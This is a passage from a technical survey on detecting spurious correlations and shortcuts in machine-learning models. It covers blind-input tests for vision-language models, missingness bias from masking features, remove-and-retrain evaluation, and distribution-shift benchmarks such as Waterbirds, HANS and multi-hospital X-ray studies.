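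These models date from 2025. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reported that ten base models also gave mirage answers for 45–88% of blank or wrong images. Further training reduced this rate to 3–18%, and to zero for blank images, but the models then sometimes declined to answer questions about valid images. This supports the Phantom-0 result but doesn't repeat the comparison on the six benchmarks.

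### Correcting for lucky guesses

The mirage score is not adjusted for chance. If each question has four options, and a model is right 35% of the time without the image and 50% with it, its mirage score is 35/50 = 70%. But guessing gives 25%, so the model is 10 points above chance without the image and 25 points above chance with it. It has kept only 40% of its above-chance accuracy. A model that was also right 50% of the time with the image, but could only guess without it, would still have a mirage score of 25/50 = 50%.

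Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, use the corrected ratio

(accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance).

A small multimodal model had nearly equal uncorrected ratios on the benchmarks BLINK and MathVerse, 0.83 and 0.85, but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. The image was therefore much more important for BLINK than the uncorrected ratio suggested.

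The correction also changes the results in *Mirage*. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions (47.9%) correctly without images and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is 63%, which falls to 45% after correcting for guessing among four options. Guessing inflates the score more on VQA-RAD, where every question has a yes-or-no answer. A model that is right 70% of the time with images could guess at random without them and still have a mirage score of 71%.

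However, chance doesn't explain all of the accuracy that remains without images. On open questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, Ye and colleagues found that the model Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy without images. On a task that requires reading a point's coordinates from a plot, the same model scored zero without them.

### Where the answers come from

A model may answer a question without the visual input because it knows something about the world or because it has learned patterns in the benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. A model can estimate the height of a refrigerator in a video from what it knows about refrigerators. It can also learn that the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a video benchmark that tests spatial reasoning, is "2".

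To measure the second kind of shortcut, Brown and colleagues split a benchmark's questions into five parts. They trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four parts, tested it on the fifth, and rotated until they had tested every question. They then compared its score with that of the same model before this training:

| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training | Gain in points |
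|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them. On MMMU, a set of academic questions, the model learned almost nothing from the other questions. Yet GPT-4o, a larger model, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU without images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from its earlier training, though the test can't rule out that GPT-4o had seen some of the questions before.

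Such patterns also affect models that receive the images. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them. Someone who saw only the first figure might think the model had become much better at understanding space.

Withholding every image can miss a shortcut that lies in one of them. In *ASTERISM* (2026), Cho, Lee and colleagues examined 32,688 questions with several images each, from 19 benchmarks, and found that one image or the text alone was enough to answer 24.2% of them. They then tested 23 models on questions with two to six images, turning all but one image grey, and computed

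recovery ratio = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only).

Subtracting the text-only accuracy corrects for lucky guesses and clues in the wording. The median ratio was 0.78 on questions that Cho and colleagues had judged answerable from one image or the text, and 0.18 on those that needed more. The gap remained (0.65 and 0.14) when images from other questions replaced the grey ones, which might confuse a model simply because they are unfamiliar.

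### Whether a model uses the shortcut

A successful partial-input test shows that a shortcut is available, but a model with the full input may not use it. In the bird data, a classifier trained on backgrounds alone does equally well whether the model under study uses c + s or only the sign of c. A blind test can distinguish these models, because without the bird the c + s model is still right 90% of the time, while the other would do no better than chance.

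By the corrected ratio, the c + s model keeps 93% of its above-chance accuracy without the bird, but it still uses the bird when there is one. When the birds in pictures with matching backgrounds are replaced with birds of the other kind, the model is right half of the time. A model that used only the background would always be wrong on these pictures.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did the same with sentences. They selected 600 examples that simple models could solve from clues such as the wording of the hypothesis, then rewrote the context to change the correct label. In one example, the premise has a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis has her riding it in a desert. Rewriting only the premise, so that she rides the ox in the Sahara, changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

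They tested RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on unedited examples. On the SNLI half of the edited set, it was right 76–90% of the time for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. On the other half, from a related task, it was right about 75% of the time. So the model used the context. However, its accuracy averaged 73% on the edited SNLI examples, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. It may still have relied too much on the hypothesis, though the edited examples may also be harder for other reasons.

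*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies models that look for the error in a record of an AI agent's work. It uses a more precise edit, moving one cue and leaving the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

There is similar evidence that multimodal models use images. Asadi and colleagues removed every MMMU-Pro question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without images. When given the images, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of the remaining questions correctly, far more than it would have by guessing. The same three models scored only 15–23% on the MicroVQA questions that remained. They may have made little use of those images, or the questions may have been too hard.

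Ye and colleagues test directly whether a model uses the image. They ask the same question about two pictures that differ in one visual fact, so the correct answers differ too. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, which means one that ignores the picture and always gives its most likely answer scores zero. Their small model got 45.5% of the pairs right on one such task. After long training on geometry problems with diagrams, its accuracy on geometry questions rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its score on the pairs fell to about 41%. A model can therefore improve on a visual benchmark while getting worse at reading pictures.

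Cho and colleagues looked for evidence of the shortcut in the mistakes that models make when they see all the images. They used questions that need more than one image and checked whether each wrong answer matched one that the model had given when it saw a single image. For three models, 75–85% of the wrong answers matched, compared with 46–53% for a wrong option chosen at random. The chance level is so high because a model can give a different answer for each image. The match rate stayed above chance when they excluded answers that the model also gave from the text alone.

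This is better evidence of use than blind accuracy because it concerns what a model does with the full input, but it isn't conclusive. A model might consider all the images but misread one, and it would make the same mistake whether or not the others were visible. The comparison also covers only wrong answers. A correct answer may follow from one image or from several, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that one can't tell from the output alone whether an answer given with an image present is a mirage.

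### When the test finds nothing

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a model given only part of the input does no better than chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. If the premise contains A, the label is entailment when the hypothesis contains B, contradiction when it contains F and neutral when it contains D. With a different code word in the premise, B, F and D correspond to different labels. Neither code word alone predicts the label, so a model that relies on the code words does no better than chance when given one sentence, but is always right when given both, without using any other words.

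They also found a shortcut of this kind in SNLI itself. A hypothesis-only model was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The noun doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but in the training data children near cameras are often smiling.

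Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modality Fault Lines* that removing a whole channel in a blind test, such as the video, does not separate the model's reliance on that channel from the effect of an unfamiliar input. A model may fail to use a shortcut available in the text because the blank video disrupts its processing.

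## Errors caused by the act of removal

Blanking a small part of an image can also disrupt a model. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier's answer changes from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

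The black patches themselves probably caused this result. A scan with black squares is an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the training data. Training did not determine how the model should label such a scan, but the model still has to return a label. Treating the result as the answer to a removal question would wrongly imply that the covered parts were evidence of the tumour.

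In Sridhar and colleagues' tests, such errors leaned towards "healthy", whereas random errors would partly cancel out over many scans. A systematic distortion caused by how a feature is blanked out, rather than by the loss of its information, is called missingness bias.

### Measuring missingness bias

Sridhar and colleagues use a measure that they credit to Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. Let qₖ be the share of clean inputs that the model puts in class k, and pₖ the share after random parts of the inputs have gone blank. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares:

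missingness bias = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ).

Suppose a model labels 50 of 100 clean scans "tumor" and 50 "healthy", but with patches blanked it labels 20 "tumor" and 80 "healthy". The bias is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) = −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193.

If the shares had stayed at 50 and 50, it would be zero.

In the bird model, setting the background s to 0 favours neither label, so the bias is zero. But if a black patch affects the model just as land does, blanking the background sets s to −1. The model then outputs the sign of c − 1, which is right for 97.7% of landbirds but only 50% of waterbirds. It labels 26.1% of the pictures as waterbirds instead of 50%, which gives a bias of 0.119. Its accuracy falls by 19.1 points to 73.9%.

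Blanking can do harm even when the measured bias is zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Permuting the backgrounds also lowers the bird model's score by 19.1 points, yet the model still classifies half of the pictures as waterbirds. A high bias doesn't prove a distortion either, because even a perfect model should predict "healthy" more often if the blank patches cover the tumours. Sridhar and colleagues therefore also tried leaving the central patches uncovered, where tumours are most likely, and the bias towards "healthy" remained.

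### Fills that look like something else

Jain and colleagues blacked out square patches in ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50 on the results. This convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it needs a value for every pixel. When a random half of each photograph was black, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Scattered black squares look like a crossword, so the network was probably classifying the pattern they made. Even when only a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to what was still visible.

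Three other fills hardly helped: the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. Blurring caused less bias, but it doesn't fully remove the original content.

This affects LIME, which scores regions by switching them off. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, and the top-ranked regions matched from colour to colour little more than random choices would. When they then blacked out the top-ranked regions, the network's answer changed about as quickly as when they blacked out random ones. This shows that the black patches had more effect than their location, but it doesn't show that LIME's scores were worthless, because the test itself uses black patches.

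Sound has no neutral fill either. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, replaced 1,100 audio clips entirely with one of three fills and ran three classifiers on the results. With zeros, the top label was "Silence" for two classifiers and "Music" for the third. With random noise, it was "White noise" or "Static". With each frequency held at its average level, it was most often "Mains hum", "Buzzer" or "Sine wave". "Silence" is a fair description of a clip full of zeros, but it is also one of the 527 labels the classifiers can give, so even zeros are evidence for a particular label.

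García-Peguinho and colleagues also filled in only part of each clip. They drew a straight line from the model's output for the fully filled clip to its output for the original, and measured how far the outputs for partly filled clips were from that line. On average, the sideways part of the change was 41–77% as long as the whole change. Some of this sideways movement may be legitimate, since removing a bark from a clip may leave speech as the clearest sound. But LIME and SHAP use only one class's score, so they miss the movement whatever its cause.

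### Placeholder words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when replacing a feature creates an input unlike any in the training data, the resulting score misleads people about what it measures. People expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on such an input the output depends largely on other things, such as the random numbers with which training started. The usual complaint is that one can't tell whether a model did worse because it lost information or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal think a stronger argument is necessary, because for a given trained model the cause is clearly the replacement of the feature.

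Their example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure how much a word matters, we compare the model's output for that word with its output for a placeholder that never appeared in this training. Suppose the placeholder's output is 0.9, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). If "excellent" scores 0.95 and "dreadful" 0.05, removing "excellent" changes the output by 0.05 and removing "dreadful" changes it by 0.85. If training had started from different random numbers, the placeholder's output might have been 0.1, and these two changes would have been swapped.

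Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same random words with each method and measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the words with a placeholder or used a setting that makes the model ignore the removed positions. When they filled the gaps with plausible words from another language model, accuracy was regularly more than ten points lower than with the best method. They interpret lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are more unusual for the model. That interpretation is doubtful here, because a plausible word can also change the meaning of the sentence, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

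### Impossible rows

Permuting a column can create impossible rows. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, mention a table with columns for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column might give:

| Patient | Sex | Pregnant | Pregnant after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | female | yes | no |
| 2 | female | no | no |
| 3 | male | no | yes |
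| 4 | male | no | no |

Patient 3 is now a pregnant man. No training row resembles this one, so the model has to extrapolate.

Hooker and Mentch show how shuffling a column can mislead when the model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Suppose y equals x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ closely follows x₁ without affecting y. In a row where x₁ and x₂ are both 0.1, shuffling might change x₂ to 0.9. Trees that split the rows by x₁ still predict a low y, but trees that split them by x₂ predict a high one, because a high x₂ went with a high y in training. The forest's average prediction therefore changes, and shuffling makes x₂ look important to y even though it has no effect on it.

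In a simulation with ten columns, two had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance for forests and neural networks ranked these two above three others that had the same effect on the outcome, and often above one with a larger effect. For linear regression, the ranking was correct.

Hooker and Mentch judge the scores by the true relation between the columns and the outcome. As a measure of what the model relies on, the forest's score for x₂ is partly right, because some of its trees use x₂ and would make mistakes on real rows where the two columns disagree. A landbird on water is one such row, though rare in training. For a row the model will never receive, such as a pregnant man, the score reflects only how the model extrapolates.

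Their alternatives are conditional removal and retraining with the column shuffled or missing, which all ranked the columns alike in their simulation.

### Looking for a better fill

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) say in *Back to the Baseline* that a good fill must remove information and keep the image similar to those the model knows. They measured information removal by how far the model's raw class scores fell, and similarity by the image's distance from its nearest training image in the model's internal representation. None of the existing fills they tested did both. The more information a fill removed, the further it pushed images off-distribution.

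One method searches for an image that produces only zeros in the model's second-to-last layer, and uses its pixels as the fill. This removed more information than the standard fills and kept images closer to the training data, but every model needs its own fill, and the search may not find the best one.

Another approach is to have a second model fill the gap with something realistic. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) did this for LIME with a generator called LaMa. It measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two collections of images have more similar statistics. The distance from real photographs was 6.7 with LaMa and 30.5 with LIME's usual fill, the region's mean colour. An older generator, DeepFill, did worse than the mean colour, at 56.5. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa partly because LIME typically needs 1,000 altered copies of each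 image, and the best generators are too slow for that.

A realistic fill may also restore the object it was meant to replace. In one photograph, the mask left slivers of three rose hips visible at its edges, and LaMa rebuilt the fruit from them. Widening the mask by a few pixels fixed this but also removed some of the surroundings.

The problem is worse when the model relies on a spurious background. Picard and colleagues consider a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If we remove the snow, the generator uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with snow again. If we remove the dog, it fills the gap with more snow. The model's output hardly changes in either case, so the model would seem not to rely on the snow at all.

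### Training on blanked inputs

If blanked inputs are strange only because the training data contained none, one can add some. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) does this to test attribution methods, using a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with the mean colour in every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. The new network's accuracy should fall further when the ranking is better.

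For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random. ResNet-50 was right on 76.68% of clean ImageNet pictures. With 90% of the pixels removed, the original network was right on 0.5%, but a retrained one was right on 63.53%. The pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so the original network's low accuracy doesn't show that this information was gone. The original network may have relied on fine detail that the retrained network learned to do without.

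Several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking when judged by ROAR, but ROAR has its own weaknesses. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing a method's output can often improve its ROAR score, even when the processing can't add information about the model. They trace this to a bias towards blurry masks. Cai and Ardoin (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute other misleading results to information that survives the removal, and propose a modified procedure. ROAR also takes a lot of computation. The original study needed 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation, which is that ROAR tests the retrained networks rather than the one we wanted to explain.

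Hase and colleagues avoid that last problem by training a single model on each complete text and a copy with 50–95% of its words removed. This model can be both used and explained, and it lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on average across six datasets. When they removed words at test time, its accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than an ordinary model's. However, this method doesn't help with a model that is already in use.

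Scores on some standard measures of explanation quality got worse after this training. On one of them, an explanation scores well if removing its chosen words greatly lowers the model's confidence. Such words had been easier to find on strange inputs, so part of the earlier good scores came from the strangeness.

### Models that accept missing parts

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, labels each with its position and processes them as a set of any size, so a patch can be deleted without replacing it. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, the predictions no longer concentrated in a few classes. The prediction usually stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing, and when it changed, it was still related to the picture. For example, the transformer classified one flatworm as a sea slug, whereas the ResNet had predicted "cliff dwelling".

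Removing LIME's top-ranked regions now changed the model's answer faster than removing random ones. Training with missing patches greatly reduced the ResNet's bias but made little difference to the transformer, which suggests that the transformer could already cope with missing patches.

But a model that accepts missing parts does not necessarily treat them as neutral. When Sridhar and colleagues made a vision transformer ignore the removed patches of chest X-rays, missingness bias fell only from 0.170 to 0.150. On a table of breast cancer cases, using XGBoost, a decision-tree model with built-in handling of missing values, raised the bias from 0.102 to 0.213. Their measure also counts the legitimate effects of lost evidence, which may explain part of the difference from Jain and colleagues' results.

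### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues' own method, MCal, leaves the model as it is and corrects its outputs. Let z be the model's raw scores, one for each of m classes. MCal replaces them with

Wz + b,

where W is an m × m table of weights and b is a list of m constants. It chooses W and b so that the corrected scores for a blanked input point to the class the model chose for the clean input. With two classes there are only six numbers to find. The fitting problem is convex, which means that standard methods can't get stuck at a second-best solution, and the training runs that Sridhar and colleagues timed took five seconds or less.

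The bird model shows why such a simple correction can work. When a blank background has the same effect as land, the model's score is c − 1. Adding 1 to the score gives c and raises accuracy from 73.9% to 84.1%. The remaining loss of 8.8 points comes from removing the background itself, and no correction of the output can recover it.

The missingness bias that remained with each remedy on two of the eight datasets was:

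| Remedy | Chest X-rays | Breast cancer table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Retraining on blanked inputs | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Model that accepts missing parts | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| MCal | 0.009 | 0.00002 |

Retraining was better on the brain scans, where it reduced the bias to 0.0007. The comparison also favours MCal, which used a separate correction for each fraction of the input blanked, while a single retrained model handled all fractions. With only one correction, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

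On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP picked out better features from the corrected model, in that those features alone kept more of its original confidence. However, their feature scores describe the corrected model, which may differ from the one in use. MCal also needs the raw scores for each class, which some commercial models don't provide. It learns only to reproduce the model's own answers on clean inputs, so it doesn't correct mistakes in those answers.

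### Blanking a suspected background

When blanking a background lowers accuracy, the blank patch itself may be the cause. For example, a bird classifier that ignores the difference between water and land and answers with the sign of c is right 84.1% of the time. If a large black area, absent from the training images, lowers its score by 1, blanking the background reduces its accuracy to 73.9%. This drop of 10.3 points could easily be mistaken for reliance on the background, yet swapping water and land would leave every answer unchanged.

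Another check is to black out an equal area elsewhere in the picture, away from both the bird and the suspected feature. If accuracy falls just as far, the original drop is little evidence that the model relies on the background. Repeating the test with several fills also helps, though Jain and colleagues found that different colours can share the same bias.

They also tested a case close to the search for spurious features. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs to see whether this changed which other objects the models identified. A model might, for instance, use a person as a clue that there is a surfboard. The ResNet's input had black shapes in place of the people, while the transformer's input left those areas out entirely. The ResNet's other labels changed more than the transformer's. The ResNet may have relied more on people, but the black shapes could equally explain the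 difference.

Blanking out a feature can also hide a model's reliance on it. If black affects the original bird model's output the same way land does, then blacking out the land behind a landbird leaves the output unchanged, and the background appears to have no effect. People can exploit this weakness of off-distribution probing to conceal that a model relies on a sensitive feature such as race or gender.

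## Changing the data so that a spurious correlation breaks

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested or used on. For example, a model may learn from photographs in which landbirds usually appear on land and then be tested on photographs of landbirds in front of lakes, where the background suggests the wrong label. With enough of these photographs, a tester can measure how well the model does when the background no longer matches the bird. Nothing is removed from the pictures, so they have no black patches that could disturb the model.

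Murali and colleagues define the relevant kind of shift exactly. Let X be the picture, y the label and s the spurious feature. Then

training data: P(X | s, y) × P(s | y) × P(y)

test data: P(X | s, y) × P(s) × P(y).

Only the middle factor changes, because the background depends on the bird in training but not in the test. Landbirds on water look the same in both, but they are more common in the test.

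Testers have four main ways to build such a test set:

- They regroup existing examples by label and spurious feature, and score each group separately.
- They make composites, for example by cutting a bird out of one photograph and pasting it into another.
- They create inputs with conflicting cues, in which one feature points to one label and another feature to a different label.
- They collect data in a new place, such as another hospital, where the correlation may not hold.

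Regrouping leaves the inputs unchanged, but the data must contain enough examples of the rare combinations. Compositing can create as many of these examples as the tester wants, but it does so by editing pictures. Sreekumar and Boddeti call a shift natural if it occurs in passively collected data, and give the example of a STOP sign with chipped edges. A green STOP sign would be an unnatural shift. A model that fails on green signs relies on colour, but this may never cause an error on the road.

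### The worked model with a new mix of backgrounds

The bird model answers with the sign of c + s. It is right 97.725% of the time when the background agrees with the bird and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If the two agree in a share p of the pictures, then

accuracy = p × 97.725% + (1 − p) × 50%.

The table compares it with a model that uses only the bird and answers with the sign of c:

| Share of pictures in which background and bird agree | Accuracy of c + s | Accuracy of c alone |
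|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (as in training) | 93.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 73.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 54.8% | 84.1% |

Accuracy within each group is the same in every row, and only the mixture of groups changes. At a share of 0.5, the background carries no information about the bird, which is also why permuting the backgrounds gave 73.9%. The c + s model is the better choice when the background agrees with the bird in more than 71.5% of pictures.

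Since the overall figure depends on the mixture, testers often report worst-group accuracy instead. They form one group for each combination of label and spurious feature, and take the lowest accuracy among them:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum over y and s of P(model is right | y, s).

The bird model is tested on four groups of images. It scores 97.7% for waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and 50% for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so its worst-group accuracy is 50%. No mixture of the four groups could give a lower overall accuracy, so a tester can compute this minimum without knowing how often birds and backgrounds will match in future.

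A model with higher average accuracy can have lower worst-group accuracy. The best possible rule for the training data, the sign of c + 1.1s, is slightly more accurate on that data than the sign of c + s, but its worst-group accuracy is lower, at 46.1%.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built such a dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto photographs of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

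A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Its training accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it had classified every training picture correctly, including the rare ones.

Models with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in accuracy on their worst group. Sagawa and colleagues compared two training methods, both with a strong penalty on large weights. Ordinary training gave 95.7% accuracy on average and 21.3% on the worst group. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst, gave 96.6% on average and 84.6% on the worst group.

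They also regrouped data without editing any pictures. A network that classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark was right 94.8% of the time on average, but 41.1% of the time in the worst of four groups defined by hair colour and gender. The low score in one group doesn't by itself prove that the network relied on gender, because those photographs may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as poor lighting or doubtful labels. Waterbirds provides better evidence because its test shows similar birds on both backgrounds, and all its pictures are composites, so pasted edges can hardly explain the gap.

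Worst-group accuracy is useful only if the groups match the feature that misleads the model, so someone has to suspect that feature first. Suppose someone sorts the bird pictures by label and season, and season is unrelated to the background. Each group then contains the usual mix of backgrounds, the model scores 93.0% on every group, and the worst-group accuracy is also 93.0%.

*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) explains that badly chosen groups can also make training methods fail. To use the bird example, suppose that landbirds on water, which need more weight in training, share a group with many landbirds on land. Group DRO can only raise the weight of the whole group, which weakens the link between water and waterbirds but strengthens the link between land and landbirds.

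### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested whether networks trained on ordinary photographs also rely on backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, and called the result ImageNet-9. They then cut out the main objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the test set Mixed-Same, the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in Mixed-Rand it comes from a random class. The measure of reliance is

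background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

The gap was 6–14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13–22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Finer classes reduced the gap only slightly, and more training pictures hardly changed it.

Mixed-Same controls for the effects of editing. Cutting out an object leaves rough edges and traces of the old background in both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. The network with the largest gap was right on 86.7% of the original photographs, 76.2% of Mixed-Same and 54.2% of Mixed-Rand. Comparing Mixed-Rand directly with the originals would overstate the effect of changing the background, because 10.5 points of the 32.5-point drop also occurred on Mixed-Same, where the background still matched the class.

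Editing a picture can also leak information about its class. Xiao and colleagues covered the objects in some pictures, and the size of the covered area gave a clue to the class. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds classified about 23% of these pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network output the background's class. One insect background made the network output "insect" for about half of the objects that weren't insects. These figures come from trying many backgrounds on each object, so they don't measure how often the network would make this mistake in ordinary use.

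Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they were also more accurate when the background was misleading. A model can therefore use the background without relying on it over the object. Training on Mixed-Rand pictures raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

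### Sentences that defeat a rule of thumb

In language, a test designer can break a correlation by writing new sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models for natural language inference were using a shortcut by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In MNLI, a large training set for this task, they counted 2,158 examples that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so it holds in 89% of these cases, about as often as the background matches the bird in the worked model.

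Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. For each rule they wrote ten sentence templates, five for which the rule gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They tested four models trained on MNLI. The best was BERT, which was right on 84% of MNLI's own test set. Its results on HANS were:

| Rule for answering "entailment" | Example where the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
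|---|---|---|---|
| All words of the hypothesis are in the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced", so "The lawyer danced" | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", so "The actor slept" | 98% | 16% |

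BERT was right about 55% of the time on HANS overall, but it wasn't guessing. A model that guessed would score 50% both on examples where the rule works and on those where it fails, and BERT did not. Online workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored about the same whether the rule worked (75%) or failed (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

HANS can't fully distinguish a model that uses the overlap rule from one that answers "entailment" to any unfamiliar kind of sentence. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, so both models would get the same scores. The counts from MNLI make the overlap rule the more likely explanation.

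McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples from the same templates to the training data, and BERT scored 100% on HANS. It may partly have learned the templates. When they left out passive sentences in which the hypothesis follows from the premise, BERT got all such sentences wrong, probably because it had still seen many passives in which the hypothesis doesn't follow. But the added examples also raised accuracy on short comparisons from another dataset, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, from 28% to 73% when the rule fails.

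BERT and ResNet-50 are old models, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the same design can also be used on newer models. Ye and colleagues (2026) apply it to a recent multimodal model, using paired pictures in which one visual fact changes and the question stays the same.

### X-rays from other hospitals

Medical researchers often test a model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this with 158,323 chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new X-rays from both and from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a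 random patient without it, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

The model's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the model on one training hospital at a time, where this clue is useless, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Neither is higher than the AUC in Indiana, so much of the original 0.931 probably came from telling the two hospitals apart rather than from reading their X-rays better.

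A further experiment changed only this link. Zech and colleagues drew training sets of the same size, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The stronger the link, the better the model scored on data from the hospitals it was trained on. Its lower score in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

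The metal token that Bell and Wang describe comes from this study, but the network shown to detect it had learned to identify hospitals, not pneumonia. Erasing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average almost three quarters of the regions of an NIH picture were each enough to identify where it came from with at least 95% certainty.

Testing a model at another hospital also changes much more than one correlation. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than the NIH's, and most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which are used for patients too ill to leave the ward. Its cases were labeled positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Indiana's patients were all outpatients. Any of these differences can change the AUC, and other methods are needed to measure how much each contributed to a drop.

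*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examines an even more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, researchers trained detectors on COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites and COVID-negative X-rays from the NIH, so every difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. When DeGrave and colleagues trained such models and tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the models lost half their predictive performance.

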